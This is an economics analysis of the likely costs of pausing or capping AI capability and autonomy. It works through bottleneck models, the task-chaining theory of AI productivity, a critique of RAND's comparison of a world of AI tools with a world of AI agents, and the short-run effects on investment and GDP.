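Demand for the strongest models varies greatly with the type of work. Anthropic's usage data showed that people choose its stronger Opus models far more often for coding than for chat or office work. Extra capability may be most valuable in coding. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 had crossed "an invisible capability line" in late 2025, after which they could solve much harder coding problems. That is one programmer's impression, but it fits the usage data. If models haven't yet crossed a similar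 line for most office work, or crossed it long ago, buyers have little reason to pay for the best model for that work.

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. An outside firm would pay that much only if it thought the help was worth more than most people's salaries. But OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so the figure is better evidence of heavy use than of willingness to pay.

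Prices may also be a misleading measure of the value lost under a pause. The company with the best model can charge extra only while its rivals are behind. If a pause let them catch up, the leader would have to cut prices and lose revenue, but its customers would gain and output might not fall.

### Splitting the gain between adoption and capability

Since neither test scores nor prices give the value of a step directly, an estimator usually has to go back to the task formula. Suppose that AI covers 20 percent of the economy's work, measured by its share of all costs, that people use it for 25 percent of that work, and that it saves 20 percent of the cost where they use it. The gain is

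0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 1 percent

If adoption rises to 75 percent while the models stay the same, the gain grows from 1 percent to 3 percent. If better models also raise coverage to 40 percent and the saving to 30 percent, the gain reaches 9 percent. A freeze on capability would therefore allow 2 of the remaining 8 percentage points and prevent the other 6.

Adoption triples from 25 percent, and capability also contributes a factor of three, because coverage doubles and the saving rises by half. Either change alone would raise the gain from 1 percent to 3 percent, adding 2 points. Both together would raise it to 9 percent, so the other 4 points arise only when both improve. A freeze loses those 4 points as well as the 2 from capability alone, because people would be spreading a weaker technology.

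The calculation so far assumes that people would adopt frozen models as fast as improving ones. If better models are part of the reason people adopt AI, the freeze costs more:

| Adoption share with frozen models | Gain from AI | Kept, of the 8 points to come | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (no further adoption) | 1% | 0 | 8 |
| 50% | 2% | 1 | 7 |
| 75% (same as with better models) | 3% | 2 | 6 |
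| 100% | 4% | 3 | 5 |

Each 10-point rise in adoption adds 0.4 points of output with frozen models and 1.2 points with better ones. Even if everyone used the frozen models wherever they could help, the economy would still lose 5 of the 8 points.

The inputs that Korinek and colleagues chose for their substantial scenario give a similar split. AI adds another 2.9 points to total factor productivity between mid-2026 and 2030. Rising adoption alone would deliver 0.9 points, and a freeze would lose 2.1 points, or about 70 percent of the gain. In a $30 trillion economy, that loss is roughly $600 billion a year by 2030, before counting any lost investment.

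If frozen models reached an adoption share of only 25 percent instead of 40, the loss would be 2.5 points. If existing models could already do all the work in the scenario's 2030 coverage, the loss would drop to 0.7 points. The second change is larger, so uncertainty about coverage matters more here than uncertainty about adoption.

Part of the assumed growth in the saving per task might not need better models either. Korinek and colleagues start from savings measured mostly in field trials. On the logarithmic scale they use, these are only about a quarter of the savings Anthropic estimated from conversations with Claude. Some of the difference is surely error in the conversation estimates. But if some of it exists because ordinary firms use AI badly, those firms could narrow the gap during a pause.

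Korinek and colleagues find that their three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Even if the substantial scenario were right, a freeze that began today would cause little visible economic loss in its first year, so a small early loss wouldn't show that a longer freeze would cost little.

### The bottleneck argument

The formula adds up savings as though each task contributed to output independently. Economists who expect modest gains put more weight on bottlenecks, the tasks AI can't do, which limit output however good AI becomes at the rest.

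Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks weak links. They ask what would happen if AI did one group of tasks infinitely well, while the output of every other task stayed the same. If the group accounts for a share s of spending, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises to

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

times its former level. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. Cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP would add less than 20 percent at their preferred elasticity of 0.3. At an elasticity of 0.75, the same cognitive automation would more than triple output, so the argument depends heavily on this one number.

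The loss also depends on what the displaced workers do next. Jones and Tonetti's calculation holds the output of the remaining tasks constant, as if the people and machines that AI replaced were left idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as those already there, output would rise by about 78 percent at the same elasticity of 0.3. That is too optimistic for the first few years, since an accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician. But over twenty years without a cap, much of this movement would have time to happen, so "less than 20 percent" is a poor upper limit on the loss from a permanent cap.

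The elasticity also changes what Merali's results imply. Merali multiplies AI's share of costs by the proportional rise in what people produce per hour. That is exactly right only if the elasticity is 2, meaning that when AI makes reports cheap, people buy a great many more of them. The table keeps Merali's other inputs and changes only the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from 2025 models | Gain after five more years of progress | Added by better models |
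|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 8.8% | 3.0 points |
| 1 | 7.0% | 12.2% | 5.2 points |
| 2 | 9.2% | 19.9% | 10.6 points |

If bottlenecks are strong, five years of better models are worth less than a third of what Merali's method implies. The returns from improving AI at tasks it already does soon become small, but extending it to new tasks can still bring large returns because it removes bottlenecks. A restriction that stopped AI from taking on new kinds of work would then cost far more than one that only stopped it from getting faster at the work it already does.

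Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, letting automation speed up research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, the cost of a long cap would be small, because growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. The cost would be enormous if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

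Both simulations depend on a shaky measurement of how much work American industries had automated in each decade. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT's research tool to list each industry's tasks and estimate when machines took them over. If automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT's estimates imply, the minimum rate at which machines outpaced people in the private business sector would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their finding about freezing automation in 1950 depends on the same measurement.

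The economists Ben Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are exploding but doubt that GDP will follow. They argue that growth of 10 percent or more within 10 to 15 years would require all of these conditions:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of shifting to goods that still need human work or scarce materials.
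- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

A restriction would mainly slow automation and research. If people won't buy the extra output, or if they spend their money on nursing care and beachfront land, delaying better models costs less than a forecast of explosive growth implies. Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

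Even if they are right to doubt forecasts of explosive growth, a permanent cap could still be very expensive. They consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a more reasonable baseline, and they recommend thinking about levels of income instead of growth rates. An economy growing by 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years, whereas one growing by 2 percent becomes only 35 percent larger. A cap that reduced growth from the first rate to the second for 15 years would leave the economy about a third smaller than it would have been. The true loss would be less than that, because existing models would supply some of the extra growth.

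### The case for jumps in value

On the opposing view, gains look small now because AI does only parts of jobs, and they will become large when it does whole jobs. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives the example of someone who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. People are slower at debugging code they didn't write, so if a model does the writing and debugging then takes twice as long, the model saves no time. A model that could also do the debugging would save the entire day.

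*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory around a similar idea. It models production as a sequence of steps, where AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a "chain" without a person in between. In the model, improvements in AI then raise productivity unevenly.

Suppose a job has five steps of 20 minutes each, and a person needs 15 minutes to check each unbroken run of steps done by AI. If AI can do only the first step, it saves 5 minutes. If it can do every step except the third, the person does that step and checks two runs, which takes 50 minutes. Once AI can do the third step too, the person needs only one 15-minute check. Automating the third step therefore saves 35 minutes, although a person took only 20 to do it. A pause just before that point would lose much more value than one at the beginning, even if the models were improving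 at the same rate.

A jump in capabilities could matter most in research, because new ideas raise output everywhere. RAND's growth model also has a separate threshold for automated research. EconoTimes reports estimates by the economist Ben Jones and co-authors that wide use of current AI could double research output in some fields. If AI did all the non-physical work, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, and three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, where laboratory work would limit the gain. If the doubling applies to all of these fields, a freeze would still allow between a third and a half of the potential increase in chemistry and biology, but only about 7 percent in computer science.

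More research output may not increase economic growth proportionally. A 15-fold increase in statistics papers would not make people 15 times as rich, and a new drug would still need trials in patients. Similarly, OpenAI's research doesn't necessarily move twice as fast when its agents complete twice the share of their tasks, because the remaining tasks and the wait for computing power may limit its speed.

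Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* suggests that AI could have large effects before automation is complete. In the group's growth model, annual growth may exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Jones and Tonetti find a one-time gain of less than 20 percent from perfecting a third of the economy's work. The results differ mainly because Epoch AI's model includes the feedback between output and computing power, while Jones and Tonetti's simple calculation leaves the rest of the economy unchanged.

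Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario falls between the two. By 2030, AI takes part in 30 percent of all work and GDP is growing by 15.4 percent a year, even though tasks in their model are also poor substitutes for each other. Growth can therefore be very fast for a few years despite bottlenecks, if AI spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

### Evidence that would decide between them

More debate may not settle this disagreement. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stay far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, and suggests that they start with different beliefs, not only about AI. That would help explain why AI insiders' forecasts still differ from economists' in Cunningham's collection.

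Spending patterns could test the bottleneck argument directly. If AI halves the price of translation and the elasticity is 0.3, people will buy about 23 percent more translation and spend 38 percent less on it. If the elasticity is 2, they will buy four times as much and spend twice as much. Researchers could compare prices and quantities in translation, customer support and software, where AI has already cut costs. Low elasticities in most of these markets would support Jones and Tonetti's argument, although researchers would need to watch for uses that take years to develop.

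Large firms could also measure the value of better models by withholding new models from some teams. A company could keep a random half of its teams on today's models for a year, let them improve their tools and working methods, and give the other teams each new model as it arrived. The difference in finished work would show what the new models added, including any effect on adoption. The experiment wouldn't capture new scientific ideas or effects on the wider economy, but it would measure that value far more directly than another benchmark.

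Testing for jumps is harder, because both sides expect small gains while AI does only part of a job. Flat earnings at a law firm where people still review every document are therefore weak evidence for either side. Jobs in which AI is about to take over the last few steps would provide better evidence. If output per worker rises sharply in those jobs and firms expand to use the cheaper service, a pause could be very costly for occupations close to the same point. If the time saved is taken up by approvals, waiting and work that customers still want from a person, better models are probably worth less than their test scores suggest.

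## Judging an estimate of a permanent cap: RAND's comparison of AI tools and AI agents

The RAND growth model is the most detailed attempt to estimate the cost of a permanent cap. Sytsma, an economist at RAND, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI helps people with their work but never does a job on its own. In Agent World, AI agents do whole jobs at least as well as people, and firms can create more of them by buying computing power. The gross loss from a cap on autonomy is Agent World's output minus Tool World's.

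The comparison comes from a debate about safety. The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI to remain a controllable tool, and thinks such tools could still bring transformative advances in health care, climate and development. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, argues that agents inherently outperform tools at many tasks. They disagree about how much people could produce with tools alone. Sytsma assumes the limits on what tools can do, so the simulations can't settle this disagreement.

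People already leave agents to finish long tasks by themselves, so a government that imposed this cap today would also have to ban some existing uses of AI.

### How the model works

In Tool World, annual output Y is

Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

Here K is the stock of buildings, machines and other ordinary capital, A is the level of technology, and H is the number of human workers. The exponent α is 0.35, so 1 percent more capital raises output by about 0.35 percent. Agent World adds a second kind of worker:

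Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

N is the number of agents, and ω is the number of human workers each agent is worth. If an economy with 100 workers adds 50 agents worth two workers each, its labour doubles. Output rises by 57 percent at first, then by more as firms build offices and machines for the larger workforce.

The number of agents depends on C, the stock of computing hardware:

N = χC

Each year firms spend a fixed share of output on new hardware, and some of the old hardware wears out. The price of hardware, P, starts at 1 in 2025 and falls by 15 percent a year. From a "takeoff" year somewhere between 2026 and 2030, each unit of hardware also runs more agents as the price falls:

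χ = χ₀ × (1 / P)^η

χ₀ is the number of agents a unit could run at the start, and η sets how strongly cheap hardware increases that number. By 2045 the price is about 4 percent of its 2025 level, so a dollar buys 26 times as much hardware. Depending on η, that dollar then supports between 36 and about 670 times as many agents as it did in 2025.

Sytsma calls this self-replication, but in the formula it comes from falling prices rather than anything the agents do. The agents' research in the formula improves technology in general but doesn't make agents cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers and argues that AI progress can't keep accelerating without these gains. If agents' research produced such gains, the gap between the two worlds could be larger than Sytsma finds.

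Technology improves through research:

Ȧ = λ × R^β × A^φ

Ȧ is the yearly increase in technology, and R is research effort, measured in human researchers. Sytsma sets λ so that productivity initially grows by 0.9 percent a year, and sets β at 1, so doubling research effort doubles the ideas produced. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It starts at 0.45 and can shift by up to 0.03 in either direction (Δφ) as agents take over research.

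In Tool World, research effort is the number of human researchers times (1 + ψ_tool), where ψ_tool is the boost from AI tools. In Agent World, it is the number of human researchers plus ψ_agent for every agent doing research. The Agent World formula leaves out the boost from tools, as if people who were allowed to use agents would stop using tools. This omission helps explain why Tool World grows faster than Agent World in about 2 percent of the simulations, even though permission to use agents shouldn't make anyone poorer in a model where agents do no harm.

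A larger problem is that the exponent in the ideas equation doesn't match its source. Dividing the equation by A shows that technology's growth rate is proportional to R × A^(−0.55), so when technology doubles, the economy needs about 1.5 times as much research to keep growing at the same rate. Sytsma takes 0.45 from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), whose *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measures how fast research becomes less productive. But their figure comparable to 0.55 is more than 3 for the American economy as a whole, so research would have to rise more than eightfold. Jones and Tonetti use the same form of equation and the same source, but set φ at −2 rather than 0.45.

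Sytsma's text also says a positive φ makes ideas harder to find, but the printed equation implies the reverse. If 0.45 is read the way the text seems to intend, the economy would need 1.4 times as much research instead of 1.5, which is a small difference. The gap between either figure and eight matters a great deal in Agent World. If agents made research effort grow by 20 percent a year, technology would eventually grow by 36 percent a year under Sytsma's equation, but by less than 7 percent under Bloom and colleagues' estimate.

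### Which inputs rest on evidence

Sytsma is unusually frank about the inputs and grades them by how much evidence supports each one:

| Grade | Main inputs |
|---|---|
| Well established | α (0.35); wear on ordinary capital (5% a year); population growth; savings (20–30% of GDP) |
| Some evidence | φ (0.45); number of human researchers; fall in hardware prices (15% a year) |
| Limited evidence | ψ_tool (0.1–0.9); spending on computing hardware (0.3–10% of GDP) |
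| Highly speculative | ω (1–10); ψ_agent (1–20); χ₀ (0.00001–0.01) |
| Pure speculation | takeoff year (2026–2030); η (0.1–1); Δφ (−0.03 to 0.03) |

Sytsma tested which uncertain inputs matter most by training a machine-learning model to predict the growth gap from them, then shuffling each input's values to see how much worse the predictions became. The number of agents per unit of hardware mattered most. Spending on hardware and the research ability of agents were also highly predictive. The result therefore depends mainly on these three inputs, two of which Sytsma calls highly speculative and one of which has limited evidence.

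The range for the most important input, the amount of computing an agent needs, doesn't match the calculation behind it. Sytsma measures computing in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is the work a processor does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, which on one estimate is also about the speed of a human brain. An agent that matched a brain and worked a person's hours would need about a quarter of a petaflop-day each day. Sytsma assumes in the simulations that an agent needs between 100 and 100,000, at least 400 times as much, and doesn't say why. If the brain estimate were a good guide, agents would be much cheaper and the loss from a cap much larger.

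The results also depend on how the simulations choose values from that range. If every value between 0.00001 and 0.01 is equally likely, the typical run has 16 times as many agents per unit of hardware as it would if each tenfold interval in the range were equally likely. Sytsma doesn't say which method the simulations use. Either way, an average over the runs isn't a forecast, because nobody knows how likely each value is.

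### The average and the typical run

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, each with a different random combination of the uncertain inputs. Both worlds start from the same position in 2025, and in most runs Agent World begins to move ahead within 10 to 15 years.

| | Average annual growth | Median annual growth | Average GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
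| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's GDP in 2045 is 3.55 times Tool World's, but this average is a poor description of what usually happens in the simulations. An economy that grows by 4.6 percent a year for twenty years ends up only about 1.65 times as large as one that grows by 2.0 percent. Even the average growth rates of 5.8 and 2.0 percent give a ratio of only about 2.1.

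The average is so much higher because a few runs have extremely large results. Sytsma reports that Agent World's GDP is several orders of magnitude larger in some of them. If it were 1,000 times as large in one run out of 1,000, that run alone would add 1 to the average ratio. Such runs also combine the most favourable values of the most speculative inputs.

In a typical run, the economy is about 40 percent smaller in 2045 with the cap than without it. That is still a very large loss, but it is well below the 72 percent that a ratio of 3.55 would imply.

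The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expect a smaller difference. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, the median economist expects annual growth of 2 percent by 2050 under slow progress, where AI remains an assistant. That matches Tool World, and the figure under rapid progress is 3.5 percent. If that gap lasted for twenty years, the faster economy would be about a third larger, compared with 65 percent larger in Sytsma's typical run. But the economists' 80 percent range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress is wide, running from 1 to 7 percent, and includes both of Sytsma's figures for Agent World.

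### Would a few agents be enough?

Sytsma concludes that partial adoption of agents may capture only a fraction of the benefits, which suggests that a government that allowed some agents and forbade the rest would give up most of the gain. In runs where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, growth is only slightly faster than in Tool World. Where they make up at least 90 percent, growth by 2045 is more than 30 percentage points a year faster. (The report's summary gives this advantage as 25 points or more, and its introduction as more than 15.)

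Much of this threshold may come from measuring agents as a share of all researchers, human and AI. At a share of 10 percent, there is one agent for every nine human researchers. At 50 percent there is one per human, at 90 percent nine, and at 99.9 percent 999. Going from 10 to 50 percent adds less than one agent per human, while the group above 90 percent includes runs that differ a hundredfold or more in their number of agents. Growth would seem to jump in that group even if every extra agent were equally useful.

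The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of research. When agents are cheap, firms use many of them in offices and factories as well as laboratories, so the runs with the most agent researchers also tend to have the most agent workers. In the top group, Sytsma finds that technology improves about fourfold by 2045, or about 7 percent a year on average, and that productivity growth ends at 1.4 times its initial rate. Even if that initial rate were 7 percent, the final rate would be about 10 percent. Most of the 30-point advantage must therefore come from the number of agents and the capital they use rather than from faster discovery.

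Other work offers better arguments for a threshold. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, because people still have to decide which hypothesis to test even if a computer does the calculations instantly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* likewise finds that growth slows when people become the limiting factor in partly automated research. But both arguments depend on AI being unable to do some tasks. Sytsma's simulations don't test them, because an agent in the model can replace any researcher.

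### How little the tools do

Tool World's GDP in 2045 is only 3 percent higher than it would be with no AI. One reason is that tools in the model help only researchers. If AI lets an accountant finish a tax return in half the time, the gain doesn't enter the production equation. The tools also never improve, because each run fixes ψ_tool at the start. Even at the highest value of ψ_tool, a researcher with AI produces only 1.9 times as much as one without it, which is less than the doubling that Ben Jones and co-authors think current AI could already bring in some fields.

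Three percent is low for a forecast, but not unheard of. Karger and colleagues cite a forecast based on the Wharton Budget Model, in which AI raises GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. By contrast, Anthropic estimated that existing models would raise labour productivity by 6 to 20 percent after ten years of full adoption.

Sytsma's own equations also seem to imply a GDP gain of more than 3 percent. The middle of the assumed range is a 50 percent increase in research effort. If tools provided that increase from the start, GDP in 2045 would be about 7 or 8 percent higher. A gradual phase-in might explain the difference, but the equations don't include one.

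Underestimating Tool World's GDP overstates the cost of the cap. If tools raised GDP by 20 percent instead of 3 in Tool World but added nothing in Agent World, Agent World's economy in the typical run would be about 43 percent larger than Tool World's in 2045, instead of 65 percent. The gap would probably shrink by less than this, because people with agents would use the same tools for any work they still did themselves.

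### The benefit that would make up for the cap

Sytsma also calculates how large a benefit, such as greater safety, Tool World would need to provide to make up for its lower output. The method turns each world's 1,000 possible outcomes into a certainty equivalent (CE), the guaranteed amount that a planner would value as highly as the uncertain range. The required boost b is then

1 + b = CE of Agent World / CE of Tool World

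A risk-averse planner gives extra weight to the disappointing runs, so a more cautious planner needs a smaller boost. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the least cautious planner Sytsma considers would need a boost of 23 percent, worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP, and the most cautious would need 10 percent, worth 1.2 times GDP. In a $30 trillion economy, these boosts are worth $84 trillion and $36 trillion.

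The report prints this formula upside down, which would make the boost negative. If the simulations used the printed version and Sytsma dropped the minus sign, the correct range would be about 1.3 to 3.6 times GDP.

These figures depend less on the explosive runs than the ratio of 3.55 does, and they summarize the model's results better. But two other choices affect them greatly. One is the discount rate, which is high for a loss that comes mostly in later years. If an economy grew steadily by 2.0 instead of 4.6 percent a year, the loss over twenty years would be worth 3.0 times GDP at a discount rate of 8 percent, but 4.3 times at 5 percent.

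The other choice pushes the estimate up. Sytsma values everything the economy produces, including the computing hardware that runs the agents, which people don't consume. If both worlds spent 25 percent of GDP on other investment and Agent World spent another 5 percent on this hardware, people would consume 70 percent of GDP in Agent World and 75 percent in Tool World. If the planner valued consumption instead of total output, the required boost would then fall from 23 percent to about 15 percent for the least cautious planner, and from 10 percent to about 3 percent for the most cautious.

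The planner's caution also covers only the risk that agents turn out to be less useful than hoped, because they are safe in every run. It doesn't include what people would pay to avoid a catastrophe.

### The value of an earlier takeoff

In the model's other well-known result, Sytsma values reaching takeoff one year earlier at 0.6 of annual GDP in the median run, again at a discount rate of 8 percent. The value is 0.2 or less in 5 percent of runs and 3.8 or more in another 5 percent. A reader could easily take 0.6 as the cost of a one-year pause.

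But Sytsma didn't run the model again with an earlier takeoff. The calculation takes a single path for Agent World and adds up the growth in output from each year to the next, starting just before takeoff:

V = Σ (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, divided by output in 2025

As before, r is the discount rate and t is the number of years from 2025. This measure moves the whole economy forward by a year, including population growth and all progress unrelated to agents. An economy with no AI that grew an ordinary 2 percent a year would also score about 0.2. Subtracting that leaves about 0.4 for the agents.

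Even 0.4 is probably much too high. In the printed formula for χ, the number of agents that a unit of hardware can run depends on how far prices have fallen since 2025, not on when takeoff happened. Suppose takeoff moves from 2030 to 2029. With η in the middle of its range, each unit of hardware runs 43 percent more agents in 2029, but the same number as before from 2030 on. The extra output in 2029 would fund some extra investment, but the economy wouldn't stay a full year ahead. This also explains why the takeoff year had little influence on the growth gap when Sytsma ranked the inputs. It would have had more influence if moving takeoff by a year were worth 60 percent of GDP.

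The 0.6 comes to 5 percent of GDP a month when spread over twelve months. Dividing the most cautious planner's 1.2 by 0.05 gives 24, so Sytsma infers that safety measures that delay agents by about 24 months or more would exceed the threshold that makes Tool World justifiable.

This can't be right, because 1.2 is the cost of having no agents until 2045. A two-year delay would still leave more than a decade with agents before then, so it should cost the same planner less. The two costs look equal only because they were calculated differently. One is for a very cautious planner, while the other is a median that ignores caution and includes ordinary growth.

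The 24-month limit also depends heavily on its assumptions. Using the least cautious planner's 2.8 instead of 1.2 would raise it to 56 months. Excluding ordinary growth from the monthly loss would raise these two limits to 36 and 84 months. Using the low and high values for a year's delay, 0.2 and 3.8, would change the original limit to 72 and 4 months respectively. Even a reliable limit wouldn't show that longer delays were unjustified, because 1.2 measures only what the planner gives up, not the harm that a delay prevents.

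### Which way the stated limits push

Sytsma acknowledges several limits, most of which make the loss look larger than it would be. The most important is the assumption that agents are perfect substitutes for people, so no task is ever a bottleneck. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, if AI did 95 percent of tasks infinitely well and people had to do the other 5 percent, output would rise about 3.6-fold at their preferred elasticity of 0.3. Sytsma's average run reaches about the same gain by 2045 with agents of finite ability, and output in Sytsma's model can keep growing without limit.

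Perfect substitution may be more reasonable over a longer period. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy where computing power can do all valuable work. As computing power expands, the economy automates every bottleneck, people keep only work that growth doesn't depend on, and output grows in line with computing power. This is close to Agent World, but the theory describes the long run and doesn't imply that the economy would reach that point by 2045.

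Sytsma also assumes that developers have solved AI safety. Accidents, sabotage or shutdowns would lower output in Agent World, so a cap would cost less than estimated, even without counting the harm to people. The model also leaves out transition costs, which again raises the estimated cost of a cap. Workers replaced by agents move smoothly to other work, and agents' work becomes useful output without supervision. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) criticises recent growth models for assuming that automated work turns into economic value without friction. Sytsma made a related point two months after the RAND report in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, which suggests that AI's effects may take time to arrive, as electricity's did.

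The model doesn't track energy either, even though some runs have thousands of times as many agents as people. Sytsma cites a forecast that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts of power by 2030, nearly four times what they needed in 2022. If power stations couldn't keep up, the runs with the most agents would become impossible first.

The 2045 horizon, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. The simulations stop when Agent World is growing fastest, so they miss most of what a permanent cap would cost. In a footnote, Sytsma lets the growth gap continue forever and finds that the required benefit rises from 1.2–2.8 to 2.4–7.7 times GDP. This endless sum has no finite value for the fastest-growing runs. The estimate would also be too low if agents made research much easier, since the model allows φ to change only slightly.

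Treating the world as a single economy could make the estimate too high or too low, because a country that kept to tools while others used agents might import many of the benefits or might fall permanently behind. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies. In some simulations technology spreads and the follower catches up, while in others the leader's early gains pay for more hardware and wider use, and the gap keeps growing. The follower does much better if it acts while the gap is still small, so the cost of one country's cap may depend on how soon that country would lift it.

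## Estimating the immediate shock to investment and share prices

Sytsma's model runs in one-year steps and has no stock market, so it can't show what would happen in the first weeks of a restriction. Investors would sell shares in AI companies, and some firms would cancel orders for chips and data centres. These would be the most visible losses, and many people would assume they were the cost of the restriction itself.

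### Why the losses don't add up

A pause could lower spending on AI equipment, the share prices of AI companies and, years later, the productivity of the whole economy. Adding up these three losses would count some of the damage twice.

Suppose a share entitles its owner to $10 of profit a year forever. At a discount rate of 5 percent, it is worth $200. If a pause lowers the expected profit to $8 a year, the price falls to $160. The $40 fall is the present value of the lost $2 a year, so adding the fall in price to the lost profits would count the same loss twice.

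A share price can fall even when the economy loses nothing. If a company's yearly profit per share drops from $10 to $8 because rivals catch up during the pause, customers gain the $2 that shareholders lose. If nervous investors demand a 6 percent return instead of 5, the price falls from $200 to $167 even though the company still earns $10 per share. But if better models would have let hospitals treat patients more cheaply, a pause has a cost that may never affect share prices.

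A fall in wealth can still reduce output, because people who feel poorer spend less. Goldman Sachs estimates that gains in AI shares added 0.4 percentage points to the growth of American consumer spending over the past year, worth 0.25 percent of GDP, as Lichtenberg reports. If a crash wiped out $20 trillion of American wealth and people cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for every dollar lost, they would spend $600 billion less a year, or 2 percent of GDP. That could cause a recession, though the drop in spending would be much smaller than the fall in wealth.

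### What AI investment adds to GDP

If an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment rises by $100. But GDP counts only what is produced in the United States, so statisticians subtract the $100 import and GDP doesn't change. If the company also pays a local electrician $15 to install the server, GDP rises by $15.

The AI boom adds much less to American GDP than its size suggests. Goldman expected AI investment of nearly $600 billion in 2026, about 2 percent of GDP, according to 中金在线's *高盛研报：AI总投资近6000亿美元，拉动美国GDP约0.1个百分点* (2026). But the bank estimates that this spending adds only about 0.1 percentage points to growth, mainly because most of it goes on imported chips and servers, as 方 (2026) explains in *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩*. On Goldman's figures, the boom has raised GDP more by making shareholders feel richer than through the investment itself.

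If AI investment stopped, GDP would fall by more than the 0.1 points that the investment adds to growth, because all of it would disappear, not only the past year's increase. Suppose AI investment rises from 1.5 to 2 percent of GDP in a year, and firms import 80 percent of what they buy. After subtracting imports, the half-point rise adds a fifth of that amount, or 0.1 points, to growth. If all AI investment then stopped, GDP would at first fall by a fifth of 2 percent, or 0.4 percent.

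*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the first official estimate for the third quarter of 2026 put growth at an annual rate of 3.4 percent, with investment in computers and related equipment rising at an annual rate of 37.4 percent. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), James Hamilton noted that AI investment's net contribution was more modest because companies imported much of the equipment. Statisticians later revised both the investment and the imports upwards. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Menzie Chinn found that the imports subtracted about as much from growth as the investment added.

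Subtracting imports when calculating GDP only cancels out equipment that statisticians have already counted as investment or inventories, so it doesn't show that AI investment is holding growth back. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) draws that conclusion from a calculation by analysts at the firm Euler, who found that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American third-quarter growth, which was 4.3 percent in the revised figures. But growth would not have been 5.8 percent if American companies had bought no foreign chips. The quarter may also have been unusual, because importers were hurrying to beat a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon products that was due in December.

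### What would happen if the spending fell

Neil Shearing, chief economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, thinks a pullback in AI investment could take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). The estimate is for a fall in investment, not specifically for a pause. In a $30 trillion economy, it amounts to about $90 billion in the first year. Shearing expects Taiwan and Korea to suffer more, because they make the equipment. When the dot-com boom of the 1990s ended, more of the damage fell on the United States because American factories had supplied more of the equipment.

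Shearing's colleague Stephen Brown gives further reasons to expect a slowdown rather than a recession. Data centres take a long time to build, so developers would probably finish those they had started, and technology companies have hired few people they could now lay off. Brown's forecast depends on demand for AI services staying firm, which is plausible if a pause leaves existing models on sale but much less so if their use is banned. Brown also lists falling AI shares, tighter financing and limits on data centres as separate risks, but a pause might cause all three at once.

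The people and materials that AI companies stopped using would not all stand idle. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, describes how the boom takes them from other industries:

- Businesses in several parts of the country report that they can't find construction workers, and investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Baker adds that deportations have made the shortage worse.
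- Prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, after a period in which they had been falling.
- Many economists blame AI spending for most of the rise of about one percentage point in the ten-year Treasury rate over the past year, although Baker isn't sure they are right.

If companies cancelled data centres, electricians could move to wiring flats within weeks. House building would benefit from the extra workers, since residential investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter. Factories that make specialised AI chips would take longer to switch to other products, and many of them are in Taiwan and Korea.

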